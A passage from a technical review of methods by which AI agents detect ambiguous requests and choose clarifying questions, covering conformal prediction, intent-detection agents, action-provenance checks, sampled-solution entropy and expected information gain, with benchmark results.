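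Ren and colleagues used this rule in their robot system, KnowNo. They calibrated it with 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions. If new requests resemble the calibration cases and the user answers correctly, the robot will choose the right plan at least as often as the developer specified. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the robot then asks more questions.

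In a kitchen test with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same model chose an acceptable plan in 62%. A simpler rule, which added options from the most likely down until their total probability passed a cut-off, needed help in 81% of trials to reach the same 87%.

The guarantee requires more questions when a task has several steps, because one mistake can spoil the whole task. KnowNo therefore gives each calibration sequence the lowest probability among its steps. When a robot sorted three toy food items by a person's tastes, KnowNo chose acceptable plans in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. For a task like sorting toys, few users would accept so many interruptions to meet a 75% success target.

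The guarantee also holds only on average. A cut-off calibrated on flight bookings may fail for database changes, and one calibrated on a mixture of the two may meet its target overall while failing often on one of them. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate cut-off for each type of query. Its system searches for images using an example picture and an instruction such as "make it more formal", which many images could satisfy. With thousands of candidates, no single image may have a high probability, so the system collects images, most likely first, until their combined probability reaches a calibrated total. It uses the size of this set as a measure of ambiguity, returning a small set at once and asking a question about a large one. The paper labels its results tables as placeholders, so they are not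 evidence that the design works.

### Uncertainty is not ambiguity

All these scores measure the model's uncertainty, which, as noted earlier, can be high for a clear request or low for an ambiguous one. "Count the ways to cover a 4-by-20 board with dominoes" has one right answer, but a weak model may spread its probability over several. A clarifying question wouldn't help, because the model lacks the skill to solve the problem. A model asked to "rank the players by score" may give 98% probability to putting the highest score first, which would be wrong if the request came from a golf club, because the lowest score wins in golf.

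A model's weakness can look like ambiguity, as it did in KnowNo's kitchen test. Ren and colleagues repeated the test in simulation with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E over A and B regardless of their content. Conformal prediction still met the target, but the rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%. The kinds of request had not changed, so the extra questions came from the model's bias.

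A model's confidence about an ambiguous request is harder to correct, because nothing in its belief shows that the request is ambiguous. Conformal prediction can only compensate by changing the cut-off for all new requests. If the model was often sure of the wrong option in the calibration cases, the cut-off falls, and the agent asks more questions about clear requests as well as ambiguous ones.

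One response is to measure what the user has specified without relying on the model's preferences. Suri, Mathur and colleagues do this in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* by using the parameters of the agent's tools and the values each can take. They distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in what the model predicts. Suppose a flight-booking tool accepts economy, business or first class. If the user hasn't mentioned a class, all three are still open, even if the model is almost certain that the user wants economy. This method is easier to apply to a booking form than to a program, where nobody has listed the choices in advance.

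### Separating detection from coding

The agent that does the work may not be the best judge of whether it has enough information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) separates these roles. A main agent explores the project and edits the code, while an intent agent reads the record of the main agent's actions, looks for missing information and decides when to ask the user. In the single-agent version, the coding agent does both.

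Edwards and Schuster tested a single agent and a two-agent system, in which a separate intent agent detects missing details, on an underspecified variant of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands coding harness. The single agent resolved 61.2% of the issues and the two-agent system 69.4%. An agent that received the full specifications resolved 70.8%, so adding the separate detector closed most of the gap. One possible reason is that a coding agent partway through a fix has already adopted an interpretation, while the intent agent isn't working on a fix.

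*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised paper, reports that an agent that could not ask questions resolved 54.8% of the underspecified issues. The two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of issues, averaging three on each of those. Where it didn't ask, it resolved 76.9% of issues, almost as many as the agent that could not ask (77.6%). These figures imply that the agent that could not ask resolved only about 44% of the remaining issues, where the two-agent system resolved 66%. The intent agent therefore asked mostly where answers could help.

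Every issue in the test set was underspecified, so this result does not show that the system can tell an ambiguous request from a clear one. It may have been picking out difficult issues. The asking rate also depends on the model. With Kimi K2.6, the same system asked questions on 87% of issues, nearly nine on each, and again resolved 69.4%.

Fang and colleagues included Edwards and Schuster's method in their test of four newer models on programming problems. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of questions that matched a gap not yet covered, and the second is the share of gaps that the questions covered.

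| Model | Direct prompt | With an intent agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21% / 14% | 17% / 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% / 15% | 34% / 20% |
| Grok 4.5 | 42% / 16% | 37% / 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% / 32% | 43% / 33% |

The intent agent found more gaps with every model, but the gain was small and a larger share of its questions missed. Two differences between the tests might explain this. A repair to a large project leaves a long record in which signs of missing information can appear, while a short programming problem has little beyond its own text. Fang and colleagues also counted matches with a fixed list of questions, whereas an agent can resolve an issue without asking the exact question a researcher had in mind.

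Detecting ambiguity helps little if the agent has no easy way to ask the user about it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. When it held back in OpenCode, it tended to do a dry run (going through the commands without executing them) and did not tell the user what was unclear.

### Tracing an action back to the request

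An agent that is about to act has to fill in specific values, such as a recipient, a date or an amount. If the user never supplied a value and no earlier step produced it, the agent has probably guessed. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* turns this idea into a system, ProvenanceGuard, which intercepts an action before it runs. To limit interruptions, it checks only tools that change something, for example by sending an email or moving money. A language model carries out three checks in turn:

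1. **The tool.** Its documented function must serve the current step. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money to Daniel fails.
2. **The arguments.** Each value must come from the user's words or from the result of an earlier action. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30. The source need not contain the exact value: "two months of rent" at $850 a month supports $1,700.
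3. **The interpretation.** No other action may pass the first two checks. If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, both paying and declining would pass, so the system blocks the payment, and the agent can ask. The model that makes this check doesn't see the proposed action, which reduces the risk that it will simply find reasons to approve it.

The second check exempts text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.

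The study used 11 models as judges to compare ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt asking whether an action matched the user's intent. On 148 recorded runs in which an agent had acted wrongly, mostly after an underspecified request, the single prompt missed 44.3%. A prompt describing all three of ProvenanceGuard's checks at once missed 14.7%, and ProvenanceGuard, which runs them as separate stages, missed 2.1%. On 62 faulty runs from WorkBench, a test of office tasks, the miss rate fell less, from 32.4% to 18.7%.

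False alarms matter as much as misses, because a guard that blocked everything would miss nothing. On 326 WorkBench runs that followed the expected steps, the single prompt intervened in 31.2% and ProvenanceGuard in 13.0%. WorkBench doesn't record whether a request was ambiguous, so some of those interventions may have been justified. In the first set of runs, the agent had acted properly in only 34. ProvenanceGuard caused no statistically significant rise in false alarms on these, but a moderate rise could easily go undetected in so few runs.

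Li and colleagues apply a similar rule before the agent has chosen an action. They prompt a model to propose one next action for a given interpretation of the user's goal. The model must copy any available values exactly from the goal or dialogue, and must not invent identifiers, dates or quantities. An agent that does this for several interpretations can see whether they lead to different actions. For example, if every interpretation first requires retrieving the same reservation, the agent can retrieve it before asking the user to clarify.

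Tracing works well for bookings, payments and changes to running systems, where the most dangerous guesses are often single values. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents could usually recover from a vaguely worded intention if only one target was possible, so the argument that names the target needs the strictest check. Tracing is less useful for writing code. If an agent saves its list-search function to the right file, the file name can be traced to a source and the program counts as composed text, so the second check passes whichever of the four programs the agent wrote. Only the third check could catch the guess, and only if the model recognised that the other programs were possible.

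## Detecting ambiguity by comparing sampled solutions

An agent can also detect ambiguity by sampling several solutions to a request and grouping those that behave alike. More than one group suggests that the request has more than one interpretation. The model doesn't have to judge whether the request is ambiguous, and nobody has to list the interpretations in advance.

Suppose a model writes six programs for "Write a function to search for an item in a list", and the agent runs each one on two test inputs. Both inputs use the list [5, 8, 7, 7]. Python counts positions from 0, so the first 7 is at position 2.

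| Programs | Search for 7 | Search for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | Empty value |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | Error |
| 6 | True | False |

The first input separates only program 6 from the others. The second input splits the remaining five, because they differ only when the item is missing. If the agent treats each group's share of the programs as its probability, the three groups have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the entropy is about 1.46 bits. With the first input alone, the entropy would be 0.65 bits. None of the six programs returns the positions of every match, so the agent has no sign that a user might want that.

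Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, and no general procedure can decide that. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) therefore approximates equivalence by grouping programs by their outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), a tool that compares the meaning of sentences failed to form meaningful groups of programs, and the resulting scores predicted whether code was correct little better than chance.

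### ClarifyGPT

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used this comparison to decide when to ask a user about code. Their system has four steps:

1. **Generate test inputs.** The model writes a few difficult inputs. A simple program then makes many more by altering them, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. **Compare programs.** The model samples several programs, and ClarifyGPT runs them on the inputs. If all the outputs match, it returns one of the programs without asking anything. Otherwise it groups the programs by their outputs.
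3. **Write the questions.** ClarifyGPT picks one program at random from each group and shows them to the model. The prompt tells the model to work out why the request led to different programs, and then to ask about the difference.
4. **Revise the request.** ClarifyGPT adds the questions and answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

Given the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, asked five, including one about the programming language, although the request already contained a line of Python.

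Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the test where people answered the clarifying questions, GPT-4 worked on 427 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of them as ambiguous and asked roughly three questions about each. Ten researchers and developers answered, with three assigned to each problem. The share of problems solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-Engineer. On stricter tests for the same problems, the share rose from 51.5% to 60.2%.

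The ten participants hadn't written the requests, so they inferred the intention from unit tests that showed the expected outputs. Mu and colleagues also used unit tests to score the programs. A participant's answer could therefore reveal part of the solution. The gain on the stricter set, which has about 100 tests per problem instead of three, suggests that such leaks don't explain the whole improvement.

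With a simulated user that also saw the tests, GPT-4's average over four test sets rose from 68.0% to 75.8%, and GPT-3.5's from 58.6% to 67.2%. Without the three worked examples in each prompt, the gains were only 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Most requests for text have no test inputs to run, so the agent has to group answers by meaning. The usual measure, semantic entropy, is the entropy over these groups. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) explains that two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. Asked when the film *Titanic* came out, a model might answer "1997", "it was released in 1997" and "1953", since more than one film has that name. The first two answers imply each other, so they form one group, and the third forms its own.

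The rule would separate a further answer, "December 1997", from "1997", even though both are about the same film, because the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) prompts a language model to group answers, and also tells it to keep them apart if they differ in date, number or specificity. This preserves real differences but can count extra detail as disagreement.

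*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) avoids this problem by grouping interpretations instead of answers. The model writes clarified versions of the question, and the method merges those that mean the same thing. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an average of 5.37 versions of each ambiguous question, which the method merged into 2.75 interpretations. For clear questions, it merged an average of 2.99 versions into 1.41 interpretations. Without merging, rewordings would have made many clear questions look ambiguous.

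### CLAIM

The samples can also come from different models. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) collected one answer to each request from each of five models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B, Kimi-K2 and Ling-flash-2.0. A sixth model converted the answers into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the system grouped answers with similar vectors. It flagged a request if the entropy across the groups exceeded about 0.65 bits. One dissenting model is enough to flag a request, because a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

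A reasoning model also reads the request and judges whether essential information is missing. If its judgment conflicts with the entropy, another model decides. The two conflicted on 52% of the training requests, so disagreement between answers often does not coincide with missing information.

This pipeline is too slow to run on every request, so Yang, Zhao and Dou used it to label about 10,000 examples for training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which needs only one call per request. The table shows how often each system correctly decided whether to ask. ClariLM-test contains synthetic requests, IN3 contains vague instructions for agents, and CLAMBER covers a broad range of questions. The first row is calculated from the share of requests in each set that need a clarifying question.

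| System | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asking | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
| The pipeline itself | 72.0% | 85.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama trained on entropy labels only | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Llama trained on the full pipeline's labels | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning (CLAIM) | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

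CLAIM roughly matched ClariLM, an earlier model trained on about 120,000 examples, so the automatic labels are an efficient source of training data. CLAIM was less impressive at detecting ambiguity. It did slightly worse on IN3 than a system that always asks, and it was wrong about a third of the time on CLAMBER. A model trained on the entropy labels alone did no better than chance on CLAMBER.

### Agreement on the wrong default

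Comparing samples doesn't reveal an ambiguity if the model makes the same assumption every time. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to delete "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping one copy of each. An example in the request showed that the user wanted the first, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept one copy. The entropy was therefore zero, and ClarifyGPT would not have asked a question.

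Sampled programs often agree even when the request is underspecified. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of 378 MBPP problems, sampling ten programs for each. Depending on the model and version, all ten programs behaved alike on 50% to 73% of the problems. They behaved alike and were wrong on 23% to 55%, compared with 10% to 11% of the original problems.

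"Wrong" here means the program failed the original problem's tests, so some of these programs followed a reasonable reading of the altered request. Such a program still doesn't help a user who wanted the other reading and wasn't asked. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, the models often agreed on a wrong program whether or not the request was underspecified. Lack of skill probably explains much of that agreement.

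Richter and Papadakis also repeated ClarifyGPT's dialogue using GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user. Asking questions raised the share of ambiguous MBPP problems solved from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% of the original problems. In 23% of cases, the model returned a wrong program without asking a question. After one question, the share of problems on which all samples agreed on a wrong program rose to 37%. The answers seem to have made the programs converge, sometimes on the right interpretation and sometimes on a wrong one.

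A question based on the samples can cover only the differences between them. Suppose a user wants the positions of every match, but the sampled programs all return one position and differ in how they handle a missing item. The model will ask about missing items, and the user's answer won't fix the more serious mistake of returning only one position.

Tests written by a model often fail to expose the assumption too. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, had three models write 600 test suites for requests that each left one known point undecided. In 42.7% of the suites, no test could distinguish the two possible readings. For text questions, uncertainty scores can fail to separate ambiguity from error. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the model answered wrongly, so a cut-off low enough to catch the ambiguous questions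 would also have caught many wrong answers.

### Disagreement about clear requests

Programs can also disagree because some of them have bugs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses almost the same method as ClarifyGPT to predict whether code is correct, and withholds the program when the entropy is high.

Yang and colleagues rewrote Python tasks to make them ambiguous, then measured how often two programs from the same model gave different test results. On HumanEval tasks, 14% of GPT-4's program pairs gave different results when the request was clear, and 28% did when it was ambiguous. The figures were 7% and 17% for DeepSeek-V3, and 17% and 21% for Claude 3.5. Ambiguity increased disagreement, but a model that asked a clarifying question after any disagreement would also interrupt users who had written clear requests.

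Faulty programs can be removed by checking them against examples in the request. Jia and colleagues' system, SpecFix, discards every group that fails an example and picks the largest one left. If no group passes, it has the model repair a program until it passes. It then rewrites the request to match the chosen program, without asking the user. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, this raised the share of correct programs from 82.0% to 87.6%, a relative gain of 6.8%. The gain was 4.2% when using the examples without trying to reduce entropy, and 0.9% when reducing entropy without the examples.

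The examples therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and they also corrected the request about repeating connections, where sampling had found no disagreement. But nearly every problem in these tests included an example, which many users' requests lack.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) compares several answers to determine whether they disagree because the question is ambiguous, the model lacks knowledge, or both. The resulting labels are useful, since clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most in cases labelled ambiguous and least, though still slightly, in those labelled as knowledge gaps.

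Even when the groups reflect a real ambiguity, the model may ask about something else. Jia and colleagues gave an adapted version of ClarifyGPT a request to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". The programs differed on whether to apply both changes to vowels, but four of the five questions the model asked were unrelated to that difference.

### Rare interpretations and cost

A small sample can easily miss an interpretation that the model seldom produces. If an interpretation appears in 5% of programs, six samples will miss it 74% of the time and 25 samples will miss it 28% of the time. In general, k samples all miss an interpretation with probability ε in (1 − ε)ᵏ of cases. To reduce that chance to δ, the agent needs

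k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

samples. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to 299. Richter and Papadakis estimated that 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP problems would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13.04 for ten samples and $1.30 for one. The agent can stop once a second group appears, so the requests on which the programs agree cost the most.

These probabilities describe how often the model writes a program, which may differ greatly from how often users want it. The method also needs outputs it can compare, so ClarifyGPT is unsuitable for programs that take images or files or that return no value.

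### Making the samples differ

The simplest ways to expose more interpretations are to draw more samples or to raise the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Richter and Papadakis tried both with GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows how often all the samples agreed on a wrong program. The first three rows use a temperature of 0.8.

| Setting | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
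|---|---|---|---|
| 5 samples | 19.6% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 10 samples | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| 25 samples | 8.5% | 3.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 samples, temperature 0.2 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 38.5% |
| 10 samples, temperature 1.0 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% |

Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, but going from 0.8 to 1.0 helped little. These figures are also for the original problems, so they don't measure how well either change exposes deliberately added ambiguity.

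Using several models produces more disagreement. Yang, Zhao and Dou compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from five. On IN3, where 88% of requests need a question, the one-model method flagged 34% and the five-model method flagged 73%. The five-model method flagged too many requests on the other two sets. It flagged 78% on ClariLM-test, where 62% need a question, and 61% on CLAMBER, where 50% do. These totals don't show whether the method flagged the right requests.

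Much of the disagreement between different models' solutions may have little to do with whether the request is ambiguous. When Yang and colleagues compared programs from five models on HumanEval tasks, 31% of pairs differed on clear requests and 36% on ambiguous ones. Different models can also default to the same interpretation of an ambiguous request. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence that they are right, because they share training data and habits.

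A prompt can instead tell the model to produce different interpretations. Mitsui has the model list the points that a request leaves undecided and write two programs for each, differing only on that point. The system keeps a test input only if the two programs give different outputs, and a person then chooses the output they want. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method of scoring questions also depends on varied samples.

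Mitsui tested this method with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on 40 small tasks, each with one point deliberately left undecided. With each model, the method found an input that separated the two intended readings in 37 tasks. But only 37% to 40% of the points it kept concerned the one deliberately left undecided, so a user might have to make several other choices first. A model also drafted the undecided points, so the test may leave out the kinds that models don't notice.

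## Choosing the question that narrows the interpretations most

An agent that has found several interpretations of a request can usually think of several questions, and some would settle more than others. Expected information gain (EIG) scores a question by the average fall in entropy that its answer would bring. The agent computes the score before it asks, so it has to allow for every answer the user might give:

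EIG = H(now) − Σ P(a) × H(after a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the user gives answer a, and H(after a) is the entropy remaining after the agent rules out the interpretations that don't fit that answer.

### Eight candidate programs

Suppose the list-search request leaves three choices open. The function could return the position of the first match or the last, count positions from 0 or 1, and either return an empty value or halt with an error if the item is missing. These choices combine into eight programs. If all eight are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

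| Question | Programs left by each answer | Average entropy afterwards | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen if the item is missing? | 4 or 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Do you want the last match, counted from 1, with an error if the item is missing? | 1 (yes) or 7 (no) | 2.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Which match do you want, and what should happen if the item is missing? | 2, 2, 2 or 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

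The second question has a 1/8 chance of a "yes", which would leave no uncertainty, and a 7/8 chance of a "no", which would leave log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 2.46 bits. An agent that asked about one program at a time would need 4.4 questions on average, while three questions that each halve the set always suffice.

Kobalczyk and colleagues derive the general rule from two assumptions: the N interpretations are equally likely, and each has exactly one truthful answer to the question. If answer a fits nₐ of the interpretations, it has a probability of nₐ/N and leaves log₂ nₐ bits. The gain is then

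EIG = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ = Σ (nₐ/N) log₂(N/nₐ)

The last expression is the entropy of the answer, so the best question is the one whose answer the agent can least predict. For a yes-or-no question, this entropy peaks at 1 bit, when half the interpretations imply "yes" and half imply "no". A question with n equally likely answers provides log₂ n bits. Asking the user to choose among all eight programs would provide the full 3 bits, but the user would have to read eight descriptions.

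Expected information gain (EIG) treats every difference between interpretations as equally important, so the most informative question is not always the most useful. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that value of information reduces to EIG when asking carries no penalty and the only reward is less uncertainty.

### Active task disambiguation

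An agent can't list every program that fits a request, or every question it could ask, so Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, active task disambiguation, samples some of each. For each question, the agent calculates what share of the sampled programs gives each answer, then computes the entropy of those shares. It subtracts a penalty for asking, which the experiments treat as the same for every question, and asks the question with the highest score. After the user replies, it samples new programs that also meet the added requirement.

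The method relies on models being better at writing solutions than at working out which question would distinguish between those solutions. Like Kuhn and colleagues, Kobalczyk and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few clarifying questions in training.

The first test of the method used a ten-round version of 20 Questions, in which one player guesses what the other has in mind by asking yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o-mini played the user, answering questions about one of 15 animals, such as a pangolin or a swordfish. In each round, the questioning model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far, then checked the list and replaced any that didn't fit. It then wrote five questions and answered each one for all 20 animals.

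To measure progress, the model named and ranked ten animals. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if that animal was not on the list. The table gives the average scores after ten questions.

| How the model chose each question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a single question | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrote five and picked one itself | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Highest EIG, animals equally likely | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
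| Highest EIG, model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

A sample of 20 animals seems to have been large enough, since with GPT-3.5 the questions chosen by EIG with equal weights also left fewer possibilities on a separate list of 500 animals. Variety mattered too: asking for a diverse and representative set in the prompt raised the average EIG of 330 test questions from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with thirty.

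The second test used 48 programming problems from HumanEval and 47 from APPS, a harder set, leaving out problems the models already solved almost every time. The model could ask four questions, either closed or open. A closed question proposed a test case, such as an input and its expected output, for the user to confirm or reject. An open question gave only an input and asked for the output. The correct program supplied the user's answers, and the agent predicted them by running its candidate programs, so both the answers and the predictions had almost no errors.

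The table shows the share of sampled programs that passed the hidden tests after four questions. The first figure in each pair is for questions the model wrote directly, and the second is for questions chosen by EIG from five candidates.

| Benchmark and model | Closed questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | 70.8% → 85.6% | 75.9% → 85.0% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 79.6% → 81.5% | 83.5% → 83.8% |
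| APPS, GPT-3.5 | 62.4% → 71.3% | 69.7% → 77.3% |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 62.9% → 75.3% | 75.1% → 87.2% |

Some of this improvement may be unrelated to ambiguity. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that extra examples can help a model reach a correct program even when the request was clear. An input that distinguishes two interpretations often also distinguishes a working program from a faulty one.

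### Equal weights or the model's own probabilities

In 20 Questions, using the model's own probabilities gave much worse results than using equal weights. This fits Kobalczyk and colleagues' concern that a model's preferences may not match the user's.

In the eight-program example, such a mismatch can make the agent choose a worse question. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 93% to one program and 1% to each of the other seven. Asking what should happen if the item is missing now scores only 0.24 bits, because the agent is already 96% sure of the answer. Asking whether the user wants the most likely program scores 0.37 bits, so the agent asks that. If the user wants a different program, the answer rules out only one of the eight.

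Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) also found in *BED-LLM* that models were heavily overconfident about a few possibilities, even with careful prompting. Their system removes duplicate possibilities and any that contradict earlier answers, then weights the rest equally.

In a newer test, from *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026), models had to recover hidden Python functions from examples of their inputs and outputs. Each question was an input, and the function's output was the answer. Six open models needed on average 1.0 to 2.5 fewer examples with weights based on the model's probabilities than with equal weights. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

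The two results conflict less than they seem to. Chan and Cotterell gave equal weight to each sampled program, so a behaviour still counted for more if more of the programs had it. Kobalczyk and colleagues also chose their 15 animals arbitrarily and included an emperor scorpion and a manta ray, which puts a model that favours common animals at a disadvantage. Users probably intend common interpretations more often than that set of animals would suggest.

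Relying on the model's probabilities can lead to the wrong interpretation, even when it reduces the number of questions. Chan and Cotterell's system stops asking when one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the total probability, and an overconfident model reaches that point too early. Depending on the model, 34% to 63% of runs ended with a wrong program.

### Whether stronger models need the scores

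Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that choosing questions by expected information gain (EIG) helps more capable models less, but their results are mixed. In 20 Questions, EIG's lead over letting the model pick from five questions itself fell from 1.1 points with GPT-3.5 to 0.2 with GPT-4o-mini, but its lead over having the model write a single question stayed at 1.3. With the stronger model, EIG's advantage almost disappeared on HumanEval but grew on APPS, from 8.9 to 12.4 points for closed questions and from 7.6 to 12.1 for open ones.

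The difference between the benchmarks may come from how much room each left for improvement. Before any questions were asked, about 70% of GPT-4o-mini's programs for HumanEval were correct, but only about 35% of those for APPS.

Stronger models seem better at recognising a good question. Choudhury and colleagues tested models on 20 Questions with 100 possible animals, having them pick the most informative question from a list without computing a score. After 20 rounds, GPT-4o-mini had found the animal in 47% of games and GPT-4o in 70%. Computing the expected information gain (EIG) raised these figures to 88% and 93%. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the improvement may be smaller for current ones.

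### Scoring the differences between database queries

An agent can score the points on which its candidate interpretations differ and write a question only about the best one, instead of writing several questions and then scoring them. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to database requests. A language model translates the request into several queries in SQL, the standard database language, and gives each a probability. The system then compares the queries piece by piece and turns each point on which they differ into a decision variable, whose possible values are the alternatives found in the queries.

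Their example is "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", with four candidate queries:

| Query | Columns | Joining date | Department | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | After 1 January 2020 | Sales | 0.4 |
| 2 | ID and name | After 1 January 2020 | Sales | 0.2 |
| 3 | All | From 1 January 2021 | Sales | 0.2 |
| 4 | ID and name | From 1 January 2021 | Sales or marketing | 0.2 |

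The entropy is 1.92 bits. If the user confirms that they want only the sales department, which has a probability of 0.8, three queries remain, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The other answer leaves only query 4, with an entropy of zero bits. The expected entropy after the answer is therefore 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 bits, so asking about the department gains 0.72 bits. Asking about either the date or the columns splits the probability 0.6 to 0.4 and gains 0.97 bits, so either would be a better first question. After the user answers, the system removes the queries that don't fit, rescales the remaining probabilities and repeats. It stops when one query passes a confidence threshold or no differences remain.

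This makes scoring simple, because each query contains its own answer and no model has to predict one. The agent also can't ask about something irrelevant to its candidates. But like ClarifyGPT, it can't ask about anything that is the same in all of them.

Qiu and colleagues tested five ways of choosing the variable on 290 requests from Spider, a standard benchmark. Choosing by EIG produced queries that returned the right result 76.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for information gain with equal weights, 72.1% for asking about the most probable variable first and 70.1% for a random choice. Queries matched the reference clause by clause 38.3% of the time with EIG, 33.8% with equal weights and 19.0% with a random choice.

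Using the model's probabilities gave correct results for about nine more requests than using equal weights, which is weak evidence that the probabilities help. The 290 requests were those for which the model gave no query a probability of 0.7 or more, so some may have been difficult rather than ambiguous.

Adding the method to four existing systems raised each one's accuracy on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, by about three points. The best system improved from 24.9% to 27.9%. Without the method, these systems asked no questions, so the gains are better evidence for the benefit of asking questions than for the benefit of choosing them by EIG.

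Qiu and colleagues' strategy looks only one question ahead, though they describe it as globally optimal. The best first question may lead to a poor second one. Chan and Cotterell cite a 2004 proof that this approach needs at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many questions on average as the best possible plan, where p is the probability of the least likely interpretation. This guarantee is loose, since for eight equally likely programs it allows about 8 times as many questions as the best plan.

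### Searching a collection

A search engine may have thousands of candidates, and scoring every question against all of them is slow. Tran and colleagues propose scoring questions only against the images in their calibrated set. Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CLARINET*, avoid scoring during the search by training a small model to write the questions. They simulated conversations with people looking for a half-remembered book and trained the model on the questions whose answers moved the right book up the ranking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead uses a form of information gain as a reward in training.

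Chi and colleagues' collection held 1,877 books. After nine questions, the right book ranked first in 58.5% of searches with the trained model, 50.0% with a rule that picked the question likely to change the belief most, 48.9% with EIG and 42.2% with randomly chosen questions. When a few books held most of the probability, EIG kept selecting repetitive questions about the differences between them.

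This doesn't show that EIG is a poor guide, because a small model, Flan-T5-base, predicted the answer to each question for each book, and its mistakes would have distorted the scores.

### When the right interpretation is missing

EIG measures how much a question is expected to narrow the candidates, so the score is the same whether or not they include the right one. For example, if the user wants the positions of every match, asking about missing items still scores 1 bit, although none of the eight programs is right.

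In Chan and Cotterell's tests, the set of sampled programs mattered more than the choice of question. In 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, no sampled program fitted the answers. Choosing inputs by expected information gain (EIG) instead of at random saved about one example per run but changed accuracy little. Sampling more programs raised accuracy, which was still rising at 256 programs.

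Sampling new solutions after each answer, as Kobalczyk and colleagues do, gives the agent another chance to find the right one. The agent can also add "none of the above" to the options so that the user can say when all of its candidates are wrong.

### When the answers are unreliable

The scores also depend on correctly predicting the answer each interpretation implies. Running programs makes these predictions nearly certain, but a language model makes mistakes. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' game, the model listed more animals that contradicted earlier answers as those answers accumulated, so the researchers added the checks.

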